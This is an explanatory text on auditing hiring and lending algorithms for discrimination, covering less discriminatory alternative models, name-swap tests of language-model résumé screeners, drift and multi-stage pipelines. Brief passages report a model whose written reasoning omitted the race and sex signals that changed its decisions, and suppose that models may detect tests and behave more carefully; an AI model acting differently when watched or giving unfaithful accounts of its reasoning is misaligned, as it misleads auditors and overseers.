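Suppose a trial shows that 33 of the 60 newcomers would have performed well. The alternative then selects 391 suitable people, five fewer than the original, and its success rate is 74%. It is unclear whether the employer has to accept this loss. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), some lower courts require an alternative to be "equally effective" or "equally valid", while the EEOC has suggested "comparably effective". Courts have rejected expensive alternatives, especially where the benefit was doubtful, but have also said that a less discriminatory practice may involve some administrative cost. Hays and colleagues note that HUD excluded alternatives with "materially greater costs" in 2020, but said in 2023 that some increase in cost was not enough to rule one out.

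The fullest public argument about this concerns Upstart, an online lender. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that Upstart charged graduates of some minority-serving colleges more than similar borrowers from other colleges. Upstart disputed this. That December the company, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, appointed the law firm Relman Colfax to test the lending model. As monitor, the firm had access to the model and its data over about three years. Outsiders rarely get such access.

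Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the last of four reports, explains when the monitor would recommend an alternative model. A search began if any group's approval ratio fell below 0.90 and the gap was statistically significant. The alternative had to pass normal validation checks and perform about as well as the original. It could not create a significant new disparity for another group, make an existing one significantly worse, or predict much less accurately for one group than for others. An employer should apply the same conditions. In the running example, a model that moves 24 interviews from A to B could create a new age disparity if it took most of them from older applicants.

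The monitor found an alternative model that would have reduced the disparity for Black applicants, but the monitor and Upstart could not agree on how to judge whether it performed about as well as the original. The monitor calculated a range of uncertainty around the original model's performance and accepted any alternative whose estimated performance fell within that range. Upstart compared the two models directly and tested whether the difference in their performance was larger than chance would explain.

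These methods can disagree, as the example shows. With ten times as many applicants, the original model would select 3,960 suitable people out of 5,280 (75.0%) and the alternative 3,910 (74.1%). The 95% interval for the original runs from about 73.8% to 76.2%, which includes the alternative's rate, so the alternative would pass under the monitor's method. But each model selects only 600 people whom the other doesn't. Among these, the original selects 50 more suitable people than the alternative, a difference of almost 3 standard errors, so the alternative would fail under Upstart's method.

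Upstart's method is better for finding out whether a difference exists. The monitor asked the more relevant question of whether the difference matters, but an uncertainty range is a rough way to answer it. The range narrows as the data grow, so with 200,000 applicants the same loss of about one point would fall outside it, although the loss would matter no more than before. A better guide to whether a loss matters is how much loss the organisation already accepts. Relman Colfax describes lenders that let a model's performance deteriorate by 5% before they rebuild it, and that accept the same loss in exchange for a smaller disparity. A lender that tolerates a loss from an ageing model can't easily reject the same loss as too large when accepting it would help Black applicants.

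Upstart replied that, unlike a bank, it depends on outside lenders and investors who care a lot about accuracy. This argument has some force, but the monitor found that the alternative predicted default almost exactly as well as the original. The difference in accuracy arose when the comparison also counted the risk that borrowers would repay early. The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart, but warned that if an alternative must match the original's accuracy exactly, lenders will rarely adopt one, because the builders have already tuned the original for accuracy.

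Nobody used the monitor's alternative. Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, and the monitor never checked whether the alternative predicted equally well in each group. Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations, including the 0.90 trigger, and developed its own search method using adversarial debiasing. It planned to use this method to reduce disparities only where the ratio fell below 0.80, citing the cost. Upstart said its approach could substantially reduce approval disparities, but the monitor did not validate this.

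### How lenders search in practice

Interviews by Black and colleagues show how far ordinary practice falls short of these methods. They approached more than 100 people and spoke to 35, including engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists from dozens of organisations. Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair-lending law described a unit responsible for compliance. These institutions usually rank their models by risk and run a full disparate-impact analysis only on those that decide who gets credit and at what price.

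If the analysis reveals a disparity, most of the firms use drop-one analysis, and a former regulator said that companies seldom go further. One engineer called it an "old school method" that no longer works. A few firms train thousands of candidate models and choose the least discriminatory among those that perform within 1 or 2% of the best. Others accept no loss of performance. One interviewee described modellers who would reject an alternative scoring 0.49 on a standard measure of performance because the original scored 0.50. Yet the same firms might let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5% before retraining it. Business managers usually make the final decision, and they can overrule the fair-lending team and accept the legal risk.

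Many institutions also separate the people who build models from the people who test them for discrimination. Only the testers can see data on race and sex, and the builders may not even be allowed to see the test results. One engineer said that builders would be told they had to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Another left a job partly because the compliance team would hardly talk to the builders. Some firms have begun to relax the separation. One lets its builders run an automatic check that estimates a model's bias, but limits the number of runs because someone who ran it 150 times could work out the demographic information behind it. That limit also prevents the kind of broad search that works best.

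Interviewees said they did this work mainly because regulators examine them, and that they worried less about lawsuits. Bank supervisors can inspect a lender's models routinely, while the EEOC acts almost entirely on complaints. One lawyer said the institution wouldn't carry out its reviews at all without the legal risk. Firms tested mostly for race and sex because examiners seemed satisfied with that, although the law covers other characteristics.

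The study included no small institutions or state regulators, and interviewees may have described their employers' practices generously. The interviews took place before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the effects test from its rules in July 2026. If examinations were the main reason for searching for less discriminatory models, many lenders have probably begun to search less, and an auditor shouldn't assume that a procedure described in 2025 is still in use.

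### Limits on defining and finding alternatives

A claimant with enough data can nearly always produce a model that beats the original on existing records. Laufer and colleagues give an extreme example in which a lender has old records, which show who repaid, and new ones, which show who applied since the model went into use. The rule "approve everyone in the old records who repaid, and everyone in the new records" is perfectly accurate on the first set and has no disparity on the second, but it is useless for lending. A very flexible model can memorise its data in much the same way, though less obviously. Laufer and colleagues therefore define an alternative by how it can reasonably be expected to perform on future applicants, which leaves a court to judge, for example, whether a complicated neural network is a credible replacement for a simple formula.

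Two models may look equally good before launch, but data from the first year may then show that the one the firm rejected would have been less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues think that a court deciding whether the firm did wrong should use only the data the firm had at the time. All the data are relevant to deciding which model the firm should use from now on. That seems fair, so an auditor should report the comparison based on the data available at launch separately from the one based on all the data.

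Some firms argue that a disparity is mathematically unavoidable when the groups differ in their qualifications. Laufer and colleagues calculated when this is true. Measure a model's usefulness as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ is here the weight given to false positives. If group 1 has the higher base rate, a rule that is at least as useful and has no disparity exists whenever the model's usefulness is no greater than

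1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ the numbers of suitable and unsuitable people, and BR₁ and BR₂ the base rates. Suppose that 45% of the 1,200 applicants from A and 35% of the 800 from B are suitable. A perfect model would select 540 people from A and 280 from B. It could equalise the rates most cheaply by adding 80 unsuitable people from B, which would raise the false positive rate from zero to 80/1,180, or 6.8%. With λ equal to 1, the limit is therefore 0.93. The model in the earlier example of 100 applicants, with a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 17%, scores only 0.58.

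This defence is weak because real models are seldom good enough for the limit to matter. However, the calculation uses the true outcomes, which are not available when a model makes a prediction. It proves that a better rule exists, but it may be impossible to build one from the information in an application.

Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. This result only partly excuses a firm for missing a better model, because with full information about the population the firm could quickly get as close to the best model as it liked. A claimant who finds a large improvement can reasonably argue that the firm did not search very hard.

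For simple models, a complete search is sometimes possible. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) describes software that searches for the linear model (one that adds up weighted inputs and applies a cut-off) with the smallest gap in false negative rates between groups, while keeping false positives and false negatives as low as in the original model, or nearly so. The software rules out whole families of models at a time, and reports both the gap of the best model found so far and the smallest gap still possible. When the two are equal, no linear model that meets the error limits can have a smaller gap on those data.

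They ran 18 audits on three public datasets and found an alternative in every one. In 14 audits, the software proved that it had found the best linear model. In one of the others, it ran out of time but had already cut the gap from 13.9% to 3.3%. The improvement carried over to new data in 15 of the 18. With German credit records on about 200 people and 56 inputs, the search found a linear model that turned away none of the good borrowers, where the original had turned away 36%. That result is suspiciously good and looks like the memorising that Laufer and colleagues warn about. A certificate that no alternative exists is also limited, because it covers only one type of model, one dataset and one measure of disparity.

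Claimants seldom have the data or computing power for any of this. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) propose that a claimant estimate what is achievable without building a full-sized alternative. They plot prediction error against disparity and look for the frontier, the curve where neither can be reduced without increasing the other. If the disputed model lies well away from the curve, better models exist. They derived a formula for an upper bound on the frontier and for how it shifts as models and training data grow. A claimant could train as few as seven small models, fit the formula to the results, and project the curve for a model of the disputed size. She would need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and of how much data it was trained on. The defendant would have to supply everything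 except the test data.

The method would help claimants a great deal if it works outside the laboratory, but nobody has shown yet that it does. The formula applies to one measure of error (cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily) and one measure of disparity (the gap in selection rates). It also assumes a particular statistical process behind the data and a kind of symmetry in the best models. Cen and colleagues found that it held up even when these assumptions failed, but they tested it only on synthetic data. Real applicants may differ from simulated ones in ways that matter, and an error in fitting seven small models could grow when the claimant extrapolates to a large one. The method may also fail in court, because Title VII makes an employer liable for refusing to adopt an alternative, and a court may not accept that a point on a curve is an alternative an employer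 can refuse.

### Selective reporting

A firm that trains hundreds of models can choose which results to show. It might publish the one split of the data on which its model passed, or search with a method it expects to fail and then report that it found no alternative. Researchers call this manipulation D-hacking. An engineer and former regulator told Black and colleagues that many institutions want a "credible performance" of a search to satisfy the regulator. Claimants can also D-hack, by trying models on data from after launch until one looks better than the original.

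The best protection is a plan the firm writes before the search. It should name the measures of disparity and performance, the loss the firm will accept, the methods, and the stopping rule. The auditor should then ask for the log of every candidate, including the failures, and if possible run the final test on records the firm has never seen. Many lenders also write a memorandum for regulators explaining which alternatives they found and why they rejected them. The auditor can compare this memorandum with the log.

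Even if a firm searched honestly, its log will often contain a rejected model that later turns out to be less discriminatory than the chosen one. When Laufer and colleagues picked the best of 100 random forests on one set of income records, the model they picked was also the best on new records only 30 to 37% of the time. They argue that the law shouldn't punish firms merely for having rejected a better model. Otherwise firms would have a reason to search less or to delete their logs. A firm has more to explain if it rejected a model with a clearly smaller gap on the data it had at the time.

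### Using protected data in the search

Telling which of two models is less discriminatory requires knowing or estimating which groups people belong to. American scholars disagree about whether a firm that uses this information to change its model commits disparate treatment. Chien and colleagues list Barocas and Selbst among those who have argued that race-aware systems amount to disparate treatment, and Hellman among those who accept such systems with proper safeguards.

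A firm takes the least risk if it uses group data only to compare finished models. The chosen model applies the same rule to everyone and never takes race as an input. One engineer told Black and colleagues that lawyers at the engineer's firm had approved this kind of search because it kept the demographic data at "arm's length" from training.

Many lenders avoid a disparity penalty because it uses the data more directly, but Black and colleagues think these lenders read the law too strictly. However, a model that can reduce its penalty by selecting more women may learn to reward membership of a women's sports club, even if this has nothing to do with the job. An employer who added such a rule by hand would be deliberately using a proxy for sex. An auditor can check for this by finding which inputs explain why the alternative model selects people the original did not, and whether each of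 those inputs is related to the job.

The Office of Legal Counsel's objection to neutral changes goes much further, and would cast doubt on choosing any model because it has a smaller disparity. Until a court decides the question, employers run some legal risk whether they search for a less discriminatory model or refuse to.

After *Ricci*, the employer in the example would be safer adopting the alternative for its next round of hiring than using it to rerank the current 2,000 applicants. Reranking would take interviews away from 60 people, 42 of them from group A, and each of those 42 could bring much the same complaint as the New Haven firefighters did.

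## Testing with applications that differ only in the group signal

An auditor can use a matched-input test to find out whether a system would treat the same applicant differently if she seemed to belong to another group, which selection rates can't show. The auditor submits two applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, such as a name, and compares the outputs. Housing testers ran similar tests in person in the 1950s, and Bertrand and Mullainathan ran one with résumés in Boston and Chicago, in a study published in 2004. They could not send one employer the same résumé twice without arousing suspicion, so they assigned names at random to different résumés and compared averages. With software, an auditor can usually submit the same document as many times as needed.

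Later résumé studies provide a human benchmark. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to large American companies. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) report in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate in that experiment by 2.1 percentage points.

The method has become more important since employers began screening applications with large language models, which read and write free text. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, point out that such a model can rate applicants without being trained on any employer's past ratings. The auditor may therefore find no prediction target or hiring records to examine. A signal of group membership can also appear anywhere in the text.

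### The procedure

1. Choose the signal. A name can suggest race and sex, a graduation year can suggest age, and an award can reveal a disability. The auditor should check that the model notices the signal. When Gaebler and colleagues asked their models to state each applicant's race and sex, the answers usually matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. In a similar check by Keita and colleagues, models recognised only 48% of the Native American versions, so finding no effect for that group would mean little.
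2. Build the base documents, preferably from real applications for the job. Remove details that contradict the signal, such as a mention of a husband in an application that will carry a man's name.
3. Randomise which names go on which documents and, if the model compares candidates, the order in which they appear.
4. Fix the prompt and settings. Use the employer's own instructions, model version and temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. Then try a few rewordings to see whether the result depends on the exact phrasing.
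5. Repeat the calls. Submit unchanged documents several times to learn how much the output varies on its own.
6. Estimate the average difference between versions of the same document, and cluster the errors by document. Eight versions of one résumé share its strengths and weaknesses, so they are not eight independent pieces of evidence.

The auditor should compare the groups with each other, not with the original résumé without a name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that adding any name to a résumé lowered its rating from some models and raised it from others.

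### How many applications to test

A pair of applications reveals a gap only if the two versions receive different decisions. Statisticians call such pairs discordant. Let d be the share of pairs that are discordant and g the gap in selection rates that the auditor wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about

number of pairs = 7.85 × d / g².

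Suppose 6% of pairs in a pilot are discordant, and the auditor wants to detect a gap of 2 percentage points, close to the human benchmark. The auditor needs 7.85 × 0.06 / 0.02², or about 1,180 pairs. Detecting a 1-point gap would take four times as many. Without matching, detecting the 2-point gap would take about 7,600 unrelated applicants in each group, at the running example's overall selection rate of 26.4%.

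The calculation assumes one pair per base document. If the auditor makes four pairs from each document, and the differences within a document have a correlation of 0.2, the number of pairs needed rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2, to about 1,880, which requires 470 documents. Repeated calls to the model average out its randomness but can't make up for too few documents.

Suppose the auditor makes one pair from each of 1,200 applications to the employer in the running example. The model selects only the group A version in 48 pairs, only the group B version in 24, and treats both versions alike in the rest. The gap is 2 percentage points (24/1,200), or 2.8 standard errors (24/√72). The employer's selection rates differ by 9 points, so the names seem to explain only a small part of the disparity.

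### Experiments on hiring

Gaebler and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, and asked eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral to rate them from 1 to 5. The newest models were Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, from early 2024. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. With GPT-3.5, this pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt and when they replaced the racially diverse district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

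Wilson and Caliskan reached nearly the opposite result in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). They tested three embedding models built on Mistral 7B, a model from 2023. Embedding models turn each text into a list of numbers so that a program can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. They combined 554 résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations and examined the top 10% of matches. White names were significantly over-represented in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. When they compared Black men with white men, every test favoured the white men.

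These percentages are shares of statistical tests, so they do not show how much more likely a white applicant was to be selected. Which group the tests favoured depended on the choice of names. To reflect the US population, the researchers had used white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names. When the names were equally common, 51.9% of tests favoured Black applicants and 22.2% favoured white applicants.

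Tests with a simple prompt can miss a gap that appears in more realistic conditions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models on 111 real IT résumés. With a short prompt that warned against discrimination, they found almost no gaps. When they kept the warnings but added a company's name, location and culture, taken from Meta's public careers page, the three commercial models favoured Black applicants over white ones by 6 to 9 percentage points. In Mistral Small 24B, an open model, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points.

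Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. The models' explanations didn't help detect the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the signal changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. An auditor therefore can't read a model's explanations instead of running this test.

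Greater realism doesn't always widen a gap. Karvonen and Marks mostly left out detailed job descriptions, which a real employer would normally supply. In an Indian experiment with surnames that signal caste, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found little or no average bias when models had a clear job description to match applicants against.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same test on models from different years. They used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and asked each model whether to advance a candidate to a telephone interview. Fourteen models judged 24,024 pairs that differed by race, and thirteen judged 48,048 pairs that differed by sex. The table gives selected results in percentage points. A positive figure means that the model favoured white or male applicants.

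| Model | Released | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
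| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

None of the models released since 2024 significantly favoured white or male applicants. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal across generations, but GPT-3.5-turbo is their only model from before 2024. Gaebler and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 favoured women and minority applicants for teaching jobs, so the direction of the bias may depend on the task as well as the model's release year. GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the sex test, a difference that needs explaining because the prompt was the same.

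*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) examined two of the newest models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models scored 572 CVs with varied signals of sex, ethnicity and region of origin, and the signals had no significant effect on either model's scores or rankings. The models also scored the unchanged CVs seven times. In a typical run, about 30% of the candidates on Luna's usual five-person shortlists dropped out, and 18% of those on Sol's. Changing the demographic signal altered the shortlists about as much as running the model again.

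An auditor who scored each CV only once could easily have attributed these changes to the names. But the same randomness can hide a small bias, so the result is weak evidence that the two models are fair. Ul Haq and colleagues also tested JEV, a specialised decision model whose scores hardly change between runs. They found many statistically significant differences in its scores, but none larger than 0.37 points on a scale of 100.

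Most of these experiments concern race and sex, though age may matter more. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten open models, all released in 2025 or later, to choose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. They signalled age through the graduation date, ran each version 20 times, and put the altered candidate first in half the runs. The models chose the older version 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points less often than the younger one. Of the older candidates, 20.1% were usually passed over by at least nine of the ten models, compared with 14.5% of the younger ones. An older applicant rejected by one employer could therefore meet the same bias at the next, even if that employer uses a different model.

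*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations, stating each candidate's characteristics explicitly. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. Human employers in earlier experiments penalized disability much more, giving disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses.

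### Why the results differ

Some of the difference comes from post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Wang, Shen and Thaler compared ten models before and after this stage. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold, and the penalty for disability more than doubled. Bone and colleagues found a less consistent effect. Two models accounted for nearly all of the average shift towards Black candidates, but eight of the ten became less favourable to older candidates. Developers may have paid less attention to age and disability than to race and sex, but neither study proves that this is the cause.

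The result can also depend on which output is tested. GPT-4o-mini advanced women more often than men in the test by Gao and colleagues, but it estimated higher salaries for men in an experiment by Keita and colleagues. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Every model estimated a higher average salary for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8%.

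The names were only part of the reason. The male versions also used words such as "technical", and the female versions words such as "understanding". In a follow-up with 300 résumés, the researchers varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Where these three had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the wording for the rest. An auditor who changes several signals together can't attribute the whole difference to any one of them.

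Studies also report their results in different units. Selecting women 13% more often would add 6.5 percentage points to a selection rate of 50%, but only 1.3 points to a rate of 10%. The figures need to be in the same unit before experiments can be compared.

An average can also hide effects that cancel out. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries by four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Changing the name hardly affected the factual sentences, but it sometimes changed the sentence assessing the applicant's suitability. These changes could help or harm applicants from any group, so they did not show up in group averages. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) found little discrimination on average, but the model it tested weighted the same signs of productivity differently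 across groups. The auditor should therefore report how many decisions changed in each direction as well as the net gap.

An audit result applies only to the model, prompt and task tested, at the time of the test. Even the model's name may not be enough to identify what was tested. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated a venture-screening audit a year later under the same model name and found a different pattern of bias. An employer that buys a new model shouldn't rely on a test of the old one, and a critic shouldn't cite results from GPT-3.5 as evidence about software released in late 2026.

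### Objections to the method

Critics often point out that, besides race and sex, a name may suggest social class, education, citizenship or decade of birth. Wilson and Caliskan's results show that a finding can also reverse depending on how common the names are. Auditors can reduce this problem by using many names, matching them on frequency and likely age, and adding a second kind of signal. For example, Ul Haq and colleagues found that Asian names slightly lowered JEV's scores relative to white names, but an explicit statement that the candidate was Asian had a negligible effect, so the names probably carried some other information.

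The objection that names may also signal poverty limits the conclusion more than it undermines the test. If a system marks down names common mainly among Black applicants, those applicants lose interviews whether it associates the names with race or poverty. But many Black applicants don't have distinctive names, so the auditor can't assume that the measured effect applies to all of them.

Age is harder to isolate. If the auditor gives a candidate an earlier graduation date but the same work history, the application may suggest a long period out of work. If the auditor fills the gap with 20 years of jobs, the candidates no longer have the same experience. It makes sense to test both versions and report how the results differ.

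A language model might also detect a test and respond more carefully than usual. This could explain why Karvonen and Marks found gaps only after adding realistic details, but the extra text might instead have changed how the models judged applicants, and their experiment did not test which explanation is right. The best precaution is to use the employer's real prompt and real applications, and to submit the test cases through the ordinary system. The test cases should be spread out among genuine ones, because a vendor's software can easily detect two identical applications that arrive seconds apart under different names.

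Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, argues that a name test measures the effect of a name, not of race. Her 2019 article *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* takes its title from a comedy sketch in which Murphy disguises himself as a white man. She accepts that researchers can change the signs of race in this way. But she argues that race is a social category, built from relationships and meanings that also shape where people live, study and work, so nobody can change a person's race while keeping everything else fixed. Some of those other things are, in her view, part of what race is.

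An auditor can answer this criticism of matched-input tests by making a narrower claim. If a system rejects an application only when it carries a name that people associate with Black applicants, that is good evidence of different treatment, even if the test has not isolated race itself.

Her argument still matters for the design, because the auditor has to decide what counts as the signal and what as a qualification. Gaebler and colleagues replaced applicants' colleges with one of three large, diverse universities so that the college would not reveal race. Karvonen and Marks used colleges as the racial signal, comparing Howard and Morehouse with Georgetown and Emory. Both choices are reasonable, but they depend on whether a Morehouse affiliation signals an applicant's race, counts as a qualification or does both. The auditor can't settle that with statistics, and so should explain the choice.

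### Passing the test and still having a disparate impact

A system that passes a matched-input test can still have a disparate impact. The test holds career history constant, but real applicants' histories differ, often because of earlier disadvantage. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of a model that never sees names or pronouns. Swapping names can't affect its decisions, but the model may still penalise a group based on other information in the application. When they removed names and pronouns from their real applications, the ratios between groups' selection rates changed little, and models could often still infer race and sex.

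Suppose that in the running example group A is men and group B is women. The employer's software deletes every name and selects for interview everyone who has worked without a break for the past five years. 360 of the 1,200 men and 168 of the 800 women meet this requirement, perhaps because more women have taken time off to care for children. An auditor who swaps the names on all 2,000 applications will find no discordant pairs. But the impact ratio is still 0.70, and the employer still has to show that unbroken employment is necessary for the job.

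The auditor can learn more by changing the career break itself. If adding a one-year break to otherwise identical applications sharply lowers the selection rate, the penalty for career breaks is a likely cause of the disparity, and the auditor can ask the employer to justify it.

Conversely, a model might select 30% of men and 30% of women, but would have selected 36% of the same women if they had used men's names. Its impact ratio is 1.00 even though it marks women down. In Europe, this would be strong evidence of direct discrimination, while an American claimant alleging disparate treatment may still have to prove intent. A gap that favours women or Black applicants also creates legal risk, because Title VII protects men and white applicants as well.

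## Auditing the system in use

An earlier audit result can stop being true once an employer starts to use a model, because different people apply, recruiters follow some recommendations and ignore others, and a manager may move the cut-off. Auditors call such change over time drift. Tests before launch can expose a good deal, but some causes of discrimination don't exist until people use the system. The fairness researcher Hilde Weerts overstates this a little when she argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that "you can only really determine discrimination once it has already occurred".

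### Applicants, cut-offs and feedback

A disparity can appear even if nobody changes the model. Suppose it selects 40% of applicants who have worked in the industry and 10% of those who haven't, whatever their group. Last year 60% of applicants from group A and 50% of those from group B had this experience, so the selection rates were 28% and 25%, an impact ratio of 0.89. This year the employer advertises to career changers. Applications from B rise from 800 to 1,600, but only 30% of the 1,600 applicants have the experience. B's selection rate drops to 19% while A's stays at 28%, so the impact ratio falls to 0.68.

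The employer now interviews 304 people from B instead of 200, so cancelling the advertisements would be perverse. But it must now show that industry experience matters enough in this job to justify the disparity, which it had no reason to do based on last year's figures.

A new cut-off can have as large an effect, as the earlier example of bell-curve scores showed.

Decisions also produce the data for the next version of the model, which can make an early imbalance permanent. For example, suppose 10% of benefit claims contain an error in each of two equally large groups, A and B, and an agency starts by checking 200 claims from A and 300 from B. It finds 20 errors in A and 30 in B. If it divides next year's 500 checks in proportion to the errors found, it will repeat the same split, and the new data will seem to confirm it. If it sends all 500 checks to the group with more recorded errors,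 it will stop checking A and find no more errors there.

The agency can avoid this by comparing the error rate per check, which is 10% in both groups, and by checking some claims at random every year. The selective labels problem creates a similar loop in hiring.

### Several tools in sequence

Many applicants pass through more than one tool. In this invented example, one vendor's software screens CVs and another's scores a video interview.

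| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,000 | 2,000 | |
| Passed the CV screen | 800 (40%) | 680 (34%) | 0.85 |
| Passed the video interview, of those who reached it | 400 (50%) | 289 (42.5%) | 0.85 |
| Passed both, of all applicants | 20% | 14.5% | 0.72 |

Both vendors can truthfully report that their tool passes the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.85, but the whole process fails it with a ratio of 0.72 (0.85 × 0.85), as with the licence requirement earlier. A third stage with the same ratio would lower the overall ratio to 0.61. To keep the whole process at 0.80, each of two equal stages needs a ratio of at least about 0.89, and each of three needs about 0.93.

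The multiplication is valid only if the second ratio describes people who passed the first tool. If each vendor tests its tool on all applicants, the auditor can learn very little about the combination from the two ratios. If both tools choose the same people, the second removes nobody and the overall ratio stays at 0.85. If instead both tools select the same half of A, but each selects 42.5% of B independently of the other, then 50% of A and 18% of B pass both, a ratio of 0.36. The auditor therefore has to follow one set of applicants through the whole process.

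Few audits examine a system as a whole. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, searched 4,259 documents on AI auditing and found 58 that made the connections between parts of a system central to the audit. About two-thirds of these proposed a method instead of applying one. They also cite a survey in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI evaluated the model and only 3% evaluated the full system.

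Pooling a hiring tool's results across jobs can hide disparities in individual jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes a rare study of a tool in real use, in which one vendor's tool screened 4 million applications from 3.4 million people to 150 employers. The pooled recommendations showed no adverse impact. But 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for a job that failed the four-fifths rule for their group, meaning that the tool recommended the group at less than 80% of the top group's rate. If the rates had been equal, 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian applicants would have gone forward. Some of the 1,700 job postings would fail the rule by chance, so the study is better evidence that pooling can hide disparities than of how many positions involve discrimination.

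The researchers also found that people who applied for several jobs were rejected for all of them more often than they would have been if the decisions were independent. They suspect the shared vendor is the cause, because they found no such pattern in the 83,000 invented applications that Kline, Rose and Walters sent to large companies. But real applicants differ in strength, and a weak one would often be rejected by separate human recruiters too. The invented applicants probably differed much less, which makes the comparison less convincing.

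### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to predict which welfare applications needed investigation. It passed the city's bias test but then failed in use. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw examined it together and published their findings in June 2025. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) has the fullest narrative, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* has the statistics.

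Amsterdam had good reason to be careful, because Dutch authorities had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. The city's caseworkers decided which welfare applications to pass to investigators, who could demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), it hoped above all to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much must repay the excess.

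The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. The model sent any application with a score above 0.56 for investigation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, did not. The council's comments led the city to drop some inputs, including age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that the model affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

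The city also had to choose a measure of fairness. These are Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

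The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the last measure. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

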